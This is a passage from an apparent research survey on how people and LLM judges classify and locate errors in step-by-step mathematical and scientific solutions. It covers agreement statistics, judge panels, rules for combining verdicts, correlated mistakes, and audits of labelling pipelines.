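Zheng and colleagues gave ProcessBench's annotators four examples of what makes a step wrong: mathematical errors (including incorrect use of formulas), logical errors, conceptual errors, and missing conditions or justifications. They did not ask for a type label, citing "the intractability of intentional categorization". The cosine step, for example, could count as a misapplied formula, a flawed deduction or a misunderstood concept, but the experts only had to agree that it was wrong.

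The text may also not show how the solver reached a result. In one physics problem, Llama-4-Maverick calculated a quantity as 28h² + 8h and then entered it in a matrix as 4h(2h + 1). The second expression is correct and led to the right answer, but it doesn't equal the first, and the response doesn't derive it. A wrong value could also appear without a derivation.

A step's stated rule can also conflict with its calculation. Gull and colleagues planted an error in a correct solution by changing the rule for a channel's hydraulic radius from R = A/P to R = P/A, where A is the area of the flow and P is the length of its wetted boundary. They left the calculation, 6.48/7.5 = 0.864, unchanged, so it still follows the correct rule. Two of the judges shown this step called it a conceptual error and a third did not. Someone studying what readers would learn from the solution should count the error,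 but someone studying the solver's ability to calculate might reasonably ignore it.

Newman could learn more than a transcript contains by asking the pupil to try again. Researchers could similarly ask a model twenty times, in fresh conversations, what cos(180° − θ) equals. If it nearly always answered −cos θ, that would suggest a slip, while often repeating the false identity would suggest a wrong belief. This test isn't conclusive, because a direct question may prompt the model to recall a fact that it fails to use in a longer solution. But it would provide evidence from outside the trace, whereas all six schemes assign error types from the trace alone.

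### The case for coarse categories

A teacher can choose a sensible response without knowing exactly what a pupil was thinking. In interviews by Cohn and colleagues, tutors said that treating a slip as a conceptual gap wastes time on reteaching and can convince pupils that they are bad at mathematics. If a teacher mistakes a real gap for a slip, the misconception remains. The distinction is therefore useful even if some cases are doubtful, though the harm a wrong label can do is a reason to withhold doubtful labels.

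There is some evidence that the categories help with models too. When Gull and colleagues had experts read models' wrong answers, most of those by GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B were calculation errors. Turning on extended reasoning, which gives a model room to check its work, raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy by 11.8 percentage points and Gemma's by 7.0. gpt-oss-20b made the most conceptual errors, and it was the only one of the three models whose accuracy clearly rose (by 6.8 points) when the question included the relevant equations. Part of that gain came from fewer empty responses. On the questions it answered both with and without the equations, the gain was 4.4 points.

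However, giving GPT-5.4 mini access to a Python interpreter, the obvious remedy for calculation errors, did not raise its accuracy. The model used the interpreter on only 18% of the problems, so this result is weak evidence of what regular use would achieve. With so few models, the match between error types and remedies could also be a coincidence.

Failures that look like a poor choice of method can come from execution errors. Agarwal and colleagues found that the models that failed on 5 × 5 determinants mostly used cofactor expansion, which breaks the problem into many smaller determinants, while most of the successful ones used Gaussian elimination, which takes far fewer operations. But when the researchers told five of the models to use Gaussian elimination, accuracy barely improved. The models made mistakes with the fractions within a few steps, so changing the method mostly replaced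 one kind of execution error with another.

Yoshida and colleagues compared broad and detailed categories by turning them into advice for the solver. The broad prompt contained questions about whether each step was logically valid and whether the solver had understood the problem. The detailed prompt contained five questions, such as whether the solver had checked the conditions of every theorem it used. The table gives the average number of wrong answers to 4,300 problems.

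| Solver | Ordinary prompt | Broad categories | Detailed categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,110.9 | 1,102.0 | 1,078.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 691.7 | 473.8 | 442.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,058.1 | 2,067.0 | 2,021.6 |

The detailed prompt worked best for every solver, but for Qwen3-32B the broad one achieved 87% of the improvement. The researchers had tuned the detailed prompt's wording on separate problems, so its advantage may not come entirely from the finer categories. Neither prompt used the division into conceptual, method and execution errors.

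Researchers could test that division by trying three remedies on each failed solution: supplying the relevant fact, suggesting another approach, and asking the solver to recheck its calculations. A label that predicted which remedy worked would be useful for correction even if nobody could tell what the solver had believed.

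## Studies of agreement on error types

Researchers can measure agreement on error types between two people, between an LLM judge and people, or between two LLM judges. If trained people often choose different types, the categories are unclear or the solutions contain too little evidence. If people agree with one another but not with the judge, the judge applies the categories differently. High agreement between two judges shows only that they apply the categories in the same way, and both may make the same mistakes.

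### The tutoring study

Cohn and colleagues made all three comparisons on the same 100 pupil errors, taken from transcripts of spoken mathematics lessons. A language model had already located the wrong response in each transcript, so nobody could disagree about which error to classify. Raters and judges chose from five types of difficulty or "not applicable", going through the options in a fixed order and taking the first that fitted.

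The two human raters had labelled more than 500 other examples between them while refining the codebook. They labelled the 100 responses separately and disagreed on 29. They resolved these by going back to the transcripts and the codebook, without seeing the judges' labels. The judges received the codebook, 17 worked examples and the dialogue up to the wrong response. Each judge labelled every response three times, and the majority label counted.

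| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One rater with the other, before settling disagreements | 0.588 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with the settled labels | 0.524 |
| Claude Opus 5 with the settled labels | 0.559 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash with the settled labels | 0.597 |
| Majority of the three judges with the settled labels | 0.568 |
| One judge with another | 0.755–0.781 |

The table compares the raters with each other but the judges with the settled labels, so their similar scores don't show that the judges do as well as a person. If each settled label was one of the two raters' original choices, the average rater matched 71 + 29/2 = 85.5 of them, for a kappa of about 0.79, well above that of any judge. This estimate favours the raters because they decided the settled labels themselves, so the real gap is smaller.

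The judges agreed with one another partly because they shared a bias towards "conceptual gap", which was their most common wrong choice whatever the correct label was. They labelled only 22% of procedural slips correctly and 61% as conceptual gaps. They also withheld a diagnosis less often than they should have. Each judge labelled only 9 or 10 responses "not applicable", compared with 21 in the settled labels. A newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did no better at its maximum reasoning effort (0.594).

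The 22% figure for slips is very imprecise because only six of the 100 responses were slips. Three judges each labeled those six, and four of the 18 labels were correct. Cohn and colleagues had tried to include more slips, but they selected responses using a language model's provisional labels, which often differed from the final ones.

The tutoring study is good evidence that judges can agree on a wrong diagnosis, but the percentages could be quite different for chain-of-thought solutions. The tutoring transcripts contain inaudible passages and leave out the pupils' written work, whereas a model's solution is complete as text. Pupils also make different mistakes from models.

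### People classifying models' errors

In the study by Gull and colleagues, three engineering experts agreed far more closely when they classified 137 wrong answers from four models. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.912.

The tutoring codebook also had a fixed order of categories, so such an order can't be the whole explanation. It may have helped more here, since a full solution can contain several errors and the order determines which one to label. The experts also labelled each answer as a whole, so they didn't have to agree on which step was wrong.

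The cases were probably easier as well. Calculation errors were the largest category for all four models, and an expert can check a written calculation by repeating it. Cohn and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately favoured error types that were hard to tell apart.

People agreed almost as well in a study of quantized models, whose weights are stored with fewer bits to save memory. Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, divided right answers into two categories and wrong answers into four. Two annotators labelled 300 outputs and agreed on 93.0% of them (kappa 0.906). They agreed on the type of every wrong answer, and all 21 disagreements were about whether a right answer came with enough working.

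Perfect agreement on how to classify wrong answers is surprising because the categories overlap. For example, a solver may skip a step, make a mistake as a result, and then reason correctly from that mistake. This fits both "Shortcut Collapse" (skipping required steps) and "Confidence Snowballing" (one early error spreading through otherwise correct reasoning).

The published examples don't clarify the distinction. In the snowballing example, Sam has 12 marbles, John has three times as many, and the solver gives the total as 48. The paper marks this as wrong, but 12 + 36 is 48. It also marks the shortcut example as wrong, although a car travelling at 60 miles per hour for 2.5 hours does cover 150 miles. The researchers shortened the examples to save space, which may have introduced these mistakes.

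In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had people classify 610 wrong answers to synthetic mathematics problems. An answer has a logic error if its method or initial equation is wrong, and a computing error if the equation is right but the later arithmetic is wrong. It has an expression error if its method and calculations are correct but the answer is incomplete or unclear.

Agreement on computing errors was very high for problems adapted from grade-school questions (Fleiss' kappa 0.91) but lower for those adapted from competition questions (0.70). For the other two error types, kappa was between 0.78 and 0.87. Liang and colleagues excluded answers with several independent errors that they could not reliably put in order, so agreement on an unfiltered set would probably be lower.

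People agree much less when there are many categories with vague boundaries. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from different cultures, two people had a kappa of 0.80 on whether an answer was correct. On 13 error types, their kappa was 0.41 with partial credit for related types and 0.31 without. The researchers blame the guidelines, which left room for interpretation, for instance between a "hallucinated" answer and one naming the wrong thing from the right category. Using very few categories doesn't guarantee informative labels either. In the physics pilot, most errors fell into two types, and its researchers dropped the field.

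### Judges compared with people

A judge's instructions can matter more than its ability. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) studied an error in which a solver notices a necessary detail of the problem and then drops or misuses it. For example, a solver might mention that a rate changes halfway through but keep using the old rate. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for this error in solutions to word problems in 11 languages, and native speakers checked 179 of them.

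The judge and the native speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.932) but hardly agreed on whether a wrong answer contained this error (kappa 0.093). People could recognise the error fairly consistently. A second group of native speakers also rated the wrong answers, and the two groups agreed with a kappa of 0.659 on the cases where the second group reached a clear verdict.

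The judge had received a broader definition, a different example and a different form of question. When Beesetty gave the same model the instructions written for people, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636, so most of the disagreement came from the prompt. The prompt is a less likely explanation for the tutoring judges' mistakes, because they had the full codebook. Their task was also harder, since they had to choose among six labels instead of answering a yes-or-no question.

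Some of the judge's extra labels came from faulty problems. In Beesetty's sample, the judge reported the error 1.81 times as often as people did, but only 1.17 times as often when one pair of problems is excluded. The Bengali and Chinese translations of that pair were missing a clause that the reference answer depended on, and the judge labeled the resulting mismatch a reasoning error.

On MathDebugger, judges had only three error types to choose from and were told that every answer was wrong. OpenAI's o3 still chose the right type for only 64.4% of the errors on the easier problems and 63.3% on the harder ones. A judge that always answered "logic" would have been right 52% of the time, since 317 of the 610 errors overall were logic errors.

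Liang and colleagues also report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the error types with equal weight. o3 scored 55.1% on the easier problems and 50.0% on the harder ones. Always answering "logic" would give an F1 of 68% for logic errors and zero for the other two types, so its macro-F1 would be about 23%. o3's labels clearly reflect some information from the solutions, but much less than its accuracy suggests.

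Accuracy also depended heavily on the sample. GPT-4o identified the error type correctly 57.5% of the time on the full set of harder problems but 21.5% of the time on a smaller stratified subset, below the 33% expected from random guessing. A different mix of error types in the subset may explain part of the drop.

Even correct type labels helped only slightly in repairing the answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 71.2% of computing errors without the label and 73.0% with it. Labels from a judge that gets a third of them wrong would probably help less, or not at all.

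Agarwal and colleagues' pipeline did much better on matrix problems. Its labels matched the researchers' on 92.6% of 593 wrong answers. Agreement fell from 100% on 3 × 3 matrices to 89.7% on 5 × 5 matrices. Matrix calculations have exact intermediate values, and several of the error types, such as sign errors, follow mechanical rules. The researchers report no kappa, so it is unclear how much of the agreement would occur by chance.

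### Judges compared with each other

The tutoring judges agreed more closely than judges typically do. In Beesetty's study, the kappa with Claude Sonnet 5 on the dropped-detail error was 0.348 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.049 for Qwen2.5-32B.

For the quantized models, Oladri and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to label 30,000 outputs and compared two judges on 600. The judges agreed on 71.3% overall, but their agreement varied enormously by category:

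| Category | Outputs | Judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound and complete reasoning | 227 | 90.3% |
| Right answer, incomplete reasoning | 73 | 82.2% |
| Wrong answer, required steps skipped | 155 | 80.6% |
| Wrong answer, false premise accepted | 85 | 38.8% |
| Wrong answer, early error spreads | 36 | 0% |
| Wrong answer, solver continues past the right result | 13 | 7.7% |

Agreement was highest on solutions with no errors. Across the four categories of wrong answer, the judges agreed on about 159 of 289 cases, or 55%. They never agreed that an early error had spread through otherwise correct reasoning, although this is one of the most common ways for a solution to fail.

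The judges' disagreement affects one of the study's main findings. When the researchers compressed Llama 3.2-3B to 4-bit weights, the share of its wrong answers labelled as skipped steps rose from 44% to 78%, and the share labelled as a spreading error fell from 15.8% to 0.2%. The researchers therefore treat the fall as only suggestive. The rise is better supported, but it isn't independent of the fall, since both shares come from the same set of wrong answers. The annotators' kappa of 0.906 shows that two people could apply the categories consistently, but not that the judge applied them in the same way.

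Agarwal and colleagues used Gemini to label errors, then called it again to check the labels. In the second call, Gemini received the proposed label and the solution, but not its reasoning from the first call, and answered a question written for that label. It confirmed the label in 83.0% of cases for 3 × 3 matrices, 83.2% for 4 × 4 and 82.0% for 5 × 5.

These are confirmation rates, and a second judge that chose a label without seeing the first might agree less often. Even with the first label visible, the second pass on 5 × 5 matrices confirmed only 70.2% of arithmetic errors and 68.3% of method failures, compared with 92.7% of abandoned or invented calculations. The researchers excluded several rarer types from their analysis because agreement fell below 70%, but kept method failures.

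### How the order of checks moves errors between types

Changing the order of the categories can relabel a large share of the errors. Beesetty's judge recorded the evidence for each error type separately, and 50.1% of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one type. A rule then assigned each failure to the first type that fitted. Depending on the order, the share of failures labelled as dropped details ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, though the judge's findings stayed the same.

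A judge's strictness can have a similar effect when the judge checks the categories in order. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, examined a competition in which systems answered questions about company accounts. Each answer had to give the figure reported in the accounts and the figure implied by the accounts' internal relationships. If the reported figure was wrong, the judge recorded an extraction error and checked no further. If only the implied figure was wrong, it recorded a calculation error.

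The organisers scored the same 680 answers from a simple baseline system twice, once with a program that compared numbers and once with the official judge, GPT-5-mini:

| Verdict | Program | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 216 | 225 |
| Badly formatted | 0 | 1 |
| Extraction error | 74 | 27 |
| Calculation error | 390 | 427 |

Calculation errors made up 84% of the failures according to the program and 94% according to GPT-5-mini. Beskorovainyi points out that a lenient judge would produce this shift. If it accepts a wrong reported figure, the answer moves on to the next check, fails there and is counted as a calculation error. The organisers instead attribute the shift to GPT-5-mini recognising correct figures that were written in an unusual way. The published totals can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include how each judge classified the same answer.

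There is stronger evidence that many of the calculation errors had little to do with arithmetic. Some questions concerned figures that should never be negative, and in these the implied figure was the reported one with its sign reversed. One of the joint winners failed 14 of these questions. It made only three extraction and formatting errors in the whole competition, so at least 11 of its 12 calculation errors must have been on these questions.

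The system may have picked the wrong figure and had it accepted, or it may have added up other figures when it only needed to reverse a sign. Neither is an arithmetic error. The argument depends on the unpublished test answers following the same pattern as the practice answers, where the sign was reversed in all 110 such cases.

### How overall agreement hides failure on a rare type

Suppose that people have classified 100 errors and a judge classifies the same ones. In this invented example, the rows show the people's labels and the columns show the judge's:

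| | Judge: execution | Judge: conceptual | Judge: method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: execution | 78 | 2 | 0 | 80 |
| People: conceptual | 2 | 12 | 0 | 14 |
| People: method | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 81 | 18 | 1 | 100 |

The judge agrees with people on 78 + 12 + 1 = 91 errors. Chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.81 + 0.14 × 0.18 + 0.06 × 0.01, or about 67%, so kappa is 0.72. That would pass the benchmark of 0.70 that Cohn and colleagues set in advance for their judges. Yet the judge found only one of the six method errors, so a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the solver almost never chooses an unsuitable approach.

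Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each error type, shows the problem more clearly. It is 67% here, from scores of 97% for execution errors, 75% for conceptual errors and 29% for method errors. But the average doesn't show which type the judge misses, or that it usually labels method errors as conceptual. The full table of labels, known as a confusion matrix, shows both.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all the labels are the same. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), two experts annotating reasoning graphs, rather than error types, agreed on 92.1% of 542 items but had a kappa of −0.014. Two people who each gave a rare label to a random 4% of items would agree about 92% of the time by chance. A kappa near zero in such a case means that the experts' agreement on the common label is almost no evidence that they can recognise the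 rare one, but it doesn't prove that they were careless.

Measuring how well a judge detects a rare error type requires many examples of that type. If the judge's true detection rate is near 22%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 66 independent cases, eleven times the number of slips in the tutoring study. If the type makes up 6% of all errors, a random sample would need about 1,100 errors to include that many.

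## Panels of judges and their shared mistakes

A judge panel can correct a member's mistake only if other members avoid it. In the tutoring study, the three judges often made the same mistakes because they all leaned towards "conceptual gap", and their majority label agreed with people slightly less than the best single judge's did. Panels can help more with locating errors, because judges often miss different ones, but the benefit depends heavily on the rule for combining their verdicts.

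### Rules for combining verdicts

In the earlier counting problem, the solver counts 30, 60 and 90 twice in step 7 of 8. Suppose five judges read this solution:

- Judges A and B flag step 7 because it counts three numbers twice.
- Judge C flags step 6, objecting that three of the six multiples of 15 already appeared in step 5.
- Judge D flags step 8, objecting that 16 is too much to subtract.
- Judge E finds no error.

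Four judges noticed the same mistake, but they gave three different step numbers.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each step | No error, since no step has three votes |
| Majority vote on whether there is an error, then the most common step | Step 7 |
| Union of flagged steps | Steps 6, 7 and 8 |
| Earliest flagged step | Step 6 |
| Consolidation by another model | Probably step 7 |
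| Debate | Probably step 7 |

In consolidation, another model reads the solution and all the reports, checks each complaint and merges duplicates. It needs the judges' explanations because step numbers 6, 7 and 8 alone could refer to one mistake or to three. In a debate, the judges read one another's arguments and can defend or change their verdicts. Judge E might then notice the double counting, though a confident judge could also talk the others out of a correct objection.

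Taking the earliest flag matches the definition of the first faulty step, but a single early false alarm overrides every other judge. Suppose each judge flags a step before the true error with probability a and names the exact step with probability b. For k independent judges, the earliest flag is then correct with probability

(1 − a)ᵏ − (1 − a − b)ᵏ

In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, judges without a reference answer flagged a step before the first error in 14.7% of cases and named the exact step in 26.1%. If judges erred independently at these rates, the earliest flag would be correct 26% of the time with one judge, 41% with three, 38% with five and 27% with eight. Adding judges would also reject more sound solutions. The average judge passed 65.5% of them, so three independent judges would unanimously pass only 28%.

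### Results on Hard2Verify

Wang and colleagues compared several of these rules in their Reasoning Jury system. Each judge first lists defects without seeing the other lists. The system then either consolidates the lists or runs a debate led by a moderator, a model that chooses the next speaker and decides when to stop. The moderator never sees the problem or the solution, which is meant to keep it from steering the debate towards its own opinion. The panel adopts a defect if a majority endorses it or if nobody contests it, even if only one judge listed it.

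The table gives balanced F1 over individual steps.

| Panel | Best member | Majority vote | Union | Consolidation | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small and medium open models | 65.4 | 54.9 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 59.3 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Three runs of gpt-oss-120B | 69.3 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 82.3 |
| Three runs of Qwen3.6-27B | 60.7 | 54.5 | 73.5 | – | 72.5 |
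| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| The same four and GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 84.4 |

Pooling helped mainly by finding errors that individual judges had missed. In the panel of small and medium models, the best member found 50% of the faulty steps and the union found 79%. Majority voting found only 38%, because the judges rarely flagged the same step. However, the union also flagged about 20% of the correct steps, compared with 6.5% for the best member alone.

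Debate scored higher than the union on four panels and lower on two, with a difference of at most 3 points on each. Most of the improvement therefore came from having several independent readings. Debate and consolidation turn those readings into a single report without duplicates or contradictions.

The panel that included GPT-5.4 did 0.5 points better than GPT-5.4 alone, well within the margin of error, and its union did worse. The other four judges added little except false alarms. Three runs of gpt-oss-120B did about as well as any panel of different open models, so a panel can be useful even when its judges are all the same model.

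Checking all 200 solutions cost $12.35 with a debate among three gpt-oss-120B judges and $79.13 with Claude Opus 4.6 as a single judge, although the debate took about eleven times as many calls. Changing the moderator shifted the score by up to 3.7 points in debates, and changing the consolidating model shifted it by up to 6.4 points.

These scores may exaggerate the union's advantage in finding the first faulty step. Hard2Verify also counts propagated errors, so if one judge flags the original mistake and another flags a consequence of it, the union gets credit for both, though only the original mistake is the first faulty step. Wang and colleagues could check this without calling the judges again by scoring only the earliest step each panel flagged.

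The scores also don't cover the explanations. In a separate experiment, the model nemotron-3-super retried 877 competition solutions in which a panel had reported a defect. It reached the right answer 71.2% of the time when given only the step numbers, and 76.2% when it also received the explanations and severity ratings. The explanations evidently contained useful information, but this doesn't show how many were correct. The panel had reported defects in about a third of the solutions with right answers, and nobody checked how many of those defects were real.

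On the long traces of DeltaBench, three runs of gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 when combined by debate, 61.7 when combined as a union and 54.0 by majority vote, while the best single run scored 55.7. However, of the sections that the debate or the union flagged, annotators had marked only about 17% as faulty or unhelpful.

### The effective number of judges

If judges make mistakes independently, averaging k of them divides the variance of their error rate by k. If their mistakes are correlated, the variance falls by less. With an average correlation r between pairs of judges, the panel provides as much information about that average as

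n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. When r is 0, n_eff equals k, and when r is 1, the whole panel is worth one judge.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven developers. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference was the majority label of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so

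n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise n_eff above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would be right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Some of the apparent shared mistakes may reflect debatable labels, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

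Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges (five open models with two prompts each) choose the better of two responses. The correlation between the judges' mistakes was r = 0.206, so the ten were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges (n_eff). GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their mistakes were more alike. Their r was 0.56 on one set of 400 pairs, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges.

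A higher n_eff doesn't by itself make a panel more accurate, since ten judges guessing independently at random would have an n_eff of 10. On those 400 pairs, a panel of eleven strong and weak judges had an n_eff of 3.83, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges.

The overlap in judges' mistakes varies between tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 confident mistakes by a decision model, a cheaper alternative to an LLM judge, and reports that three LLM judges repeated them in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would be expected. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that three leading models that checked agents' work against written requirements shared only 16.1% of their mistakes on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. A correlation measured on one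 judging task is therefore only a rough guide to the correlation on another.

### Shared mistakes on individual steps

Direct measurements of r for step labels seem to be missing from the literature, but the results of Wang and colleagues allow an estimate. For gpt-oss-120B, the published recall and precision of the three runs, their union and their majority vote imply these approximate counts:

| Runs that flagged the step | Number of steps | Share labelled faulty |
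|---|---|---|
| None | 1,145 | 18% |
| One | 247 | 69% |
| Two | 181 | 77% |
| Three | 288 | 94% |

The same figures give an r of about 0.57, so the three runs were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A high correlation is expected between runs of the same model. The published figures aren't enough to calculate r for panels of different models, but they show how many faulty steps all the judges on a panel missed. The five small and medium open models missed the same 21.5% of faulty steps, compared with 7% expected for independent judges with the same individual recalls. The judges on the panel with GPT-5.4 all missed the same 11.6%, or about 90 steps, compared with about 4 expected if their errors were independent. Some of those 90 labels may be wrong or debatable, but probably not most of them.

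The gpt-oss-120B runs show why pooling works so well even though the judges share many mistakes. A step that only one run flagged was faulty 69% of the time, so a majority vote discards many more correct flags than false ones. But agreement that a step is correct is much weaker evidence, since nearly one in five of the steps that all three runs passed was faulty. That share would be lower for a better solver, because 42% of all steps in Hard2Verify are faulty. Pooling recovers errors that a judge catches in only some runs, but not those it misses in every run.

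Pooling works less well when false alarms are common. Samanta and colleagues had models decide whether their own final answers were right, using either one verdict or nine:

| Rule for rejecting an answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Any of nine verdicts | 94.6% | 30.9% |
| Majority of nine | 70.2% | 69.9% |
| All nine | 34.7% | 94.6% |

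Here, rejecting an answer if any of the nine verdicts objected meant rejecting more than two thirds of the right answers. A majority vote barely improved on a single verdict. If the verdicts had been independent, it would have rejected about 88% of wrong answers and passed about 86% of right ones. All nine verdicts were wrong on 5.4% of the right answers, which would happen about once in 20,000 answers if the verdicts were independent. These comparisons are approximate because the figures average over eight models and several rounds of correction.

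Majority voting can make a judge worse. If a judge rejects an unusual but valid step in 60% of runs, a majority of nine independent runs will reject it 73% of the time. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports this effect for solutions to linear equations, where models often rejected valid steps that departed from the standard method. *StepWiser* (2025) found consistent but modest gains from majority voting on ProcessBench. Its judges assess one given step at a time, so their votes aren't split between neighbouring steps.

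Rerunning a judge on research-level proofs may not help at all. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), ordinary judges failed in the same way in three independent trials, accepting proofs that contained false statements. The test covered only 21 proofs, too few to show how common such repeated mistakes are.

### Consensus used as the true location

Some researchers treat a panel's answer as the correct label. In their experiments with discrete thoughts, Samanta and colleagues used the earliest location whenever their three models disagreed. If one model wrongly flagged a thought before the real mistake, the label would be too early, and a solver that correctly located the first error would be marked wrong. They acknowledge that their labels are not ground truth and use them only to compare the two formats.

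In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used judges' votes as labels to train a model that finds the decisive step in failed agent runs. Three judges agreed on 766 of the 1,496 runs and split two to one on 346. The other 384 went to manual review. Jin and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would make the run succeed. But when Shen and colleagues restarted coding agents, judges' labels proved to be poor evidence of which step that was.

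A unanimous vote is strong evidence when judges err independently, because they would rarely choose the same wrong step. Suppose three judges each find the faulty step in a ten-step solution 70% of the time, and otherwise pick one of the other nine steps at random. When all three agree, they are right 99.9% of the time. Now suppose that in 5% of solutions a correct step looks so suspicious that all three choose it. Their unanimous labels are then right only 87% of the time, and the problem can't be detected from the agreement rate alone.

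Comparison with human labels can expose such mistakes. In the physics study, for example, the debating models and the physicists often named different steps. Yeadon and colleagues also excluded both debating models from the judges they tested. This precaution matters for any benchmark with consensus labels, because a judge that helped set the labels gets credit for repeating its own mistakes.

### Combining different kinds of check

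Changing how a judge checks a solution may reduce shared mistakes more than adding another judge with the same prompt. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, have a model rewrite a solution as a series of states, each listing what the solver has established so far. Every change between states needs a justification, which can be a cited result, a computation or a fact given in the problem. A judge then checks whether the justification accounts for the whole change. If a solver divides by x without establishing that x is not zero, the missing condition should show up as a change with no justification.

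Saldivar and Slivinski compared this format with an ordinary reading of the whole proof, using GPT-5.5 as the judge for both. On 95 proofs with planted errors, the structured check caught 29 of 32 hidden premises, while the ordinary reading caught 20. Each method caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors. The format therefore helped with omissions, which judges often overlook, but not with errors already visible in the text.

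Another test used natural errors, from 185 difficult questions of which the solver got 30 wrong. Theoria approved 105 answers. For comparison, each of two ordinary judges, Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex, was counted as approving the 105 answers it scored highest. Of the 67 answers that all three methods approved, 65 (97.0%) were right. The share was 93.6% for the 109 answers approved by at least two methods and 89.3% for the 140 approved by at least one.

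Saldivar and Slivinski argue that the methods complement each other because they approved mostly different wrong answers. Theoria and Claude Opus each approved 8 of the 30 wrong answers and shared 2, about as many as expected if their choices were independent (8 × 8/30 ≈ 2.1). But each shared 4 with Codex, about twice the expected number. All three approved the same two wrong answers, which contradicts the paper's statement that the two methods in a pair never fail on the same problem. The counts are too small to establish how independent the methods are, and they concern final answers, so they don't show that combining formats would locate errors better.

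A program can be more useful alongside an LLM judge than another language model, because it makes different kinds of mistakes. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compares a strict symbolic checker with a small LLM judge on 400 responses. They disagreed on 59, all of which the judge accepted and the checker rejected. The checker accepted no wrong responses in this sample but rejected some correct ones, so a person would need to review only its rejections. For step labels, a program could recompute every equation while a judge looked for missing cases and unsupported claims. The program would reject "67 − 13 = 55" however plausible the surrounding text was, but it would not detect that a proof had left out the negative numbers.

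## Audits of labelling pipelines and correction of their counts

Researchers who use an LLM judge to label thousands of errors usually check some of the labels before publishing the counts. These checks differ so much in design that a result of 90% in one study and 70% in another may be weak evidence of which labels are better. Five studies from 2026 illustrate the range.

Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first faulty step in solutions by four small models, to see whether a model's stated confidence drops at that step. In *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra mark errors in failed answers to very hard questions, then tested whether fixing one error made the answer correct. In *HOLogicBench*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-6 Astra, to diagnose answers to questions about applying legal and financial rules.

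*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two models to sort wrong answers about laboratory data by cause. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild the analyses of 48 social-science papers without the original code. A model then traced each discrepancy to a source, such as the agent's mistake or a vague description in the paper.

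| Study | Labels | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theron | 2,017 first faulty steps | The author labelled 30 solutions blind | Same step in 28 |
| Li and colleagues | 3,197 errors | Another model reviewed 48 | 42 confirmed |
| Wu and colleagues | Diagnoses of 320 answers | A person reviewed 64, seeing the diagnosis | Full agreement on 46 |
| Han and colleagues | Causes of 19,595 wrong answers | Experts reviewed all of them, seeing the label | No rate reported |
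| Kohler and colleagues | Discrepancies and their sources | People reviewed 53 discrepancies and 49 sources | 49 and 33 confirmed |

### Labelling afresh or approving a label

Theron's check is the only one of the five in which the auditor clearly worked without seeing the judge's label. Agreement between the two is therefore much more informative, because a reviewer who sees a label may accept it too easily, as could have happened in Hard2Verify's rounds of review.

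The review by Wu and colleagues suggests that overall agreement with a judge can hide disagreement on a specific question. The reviewer fully agreed with 46 of the 64 diagnoses, partly agreed with 18 and rejected none, but differed from the judge in 7 cases on whether the answer contained any definite model error. Wu and colleagues state that these figures measure agreement with an annotation the reviewer could see, not the annotation's accuracy. They kept the judge's original labels in their published counts.

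Those seven cases matter because the judge often found no definite error. The published counts imply that it confirmed an error in only 128 of the 240 wrong answers. In the other 112, it attributed the result to an ambiguous question or the scoring, or found nothing substantive. A reviewer who reads "no definite error" has less reason to search the solution for one, so the reviewer's approval is a weak test of that label.

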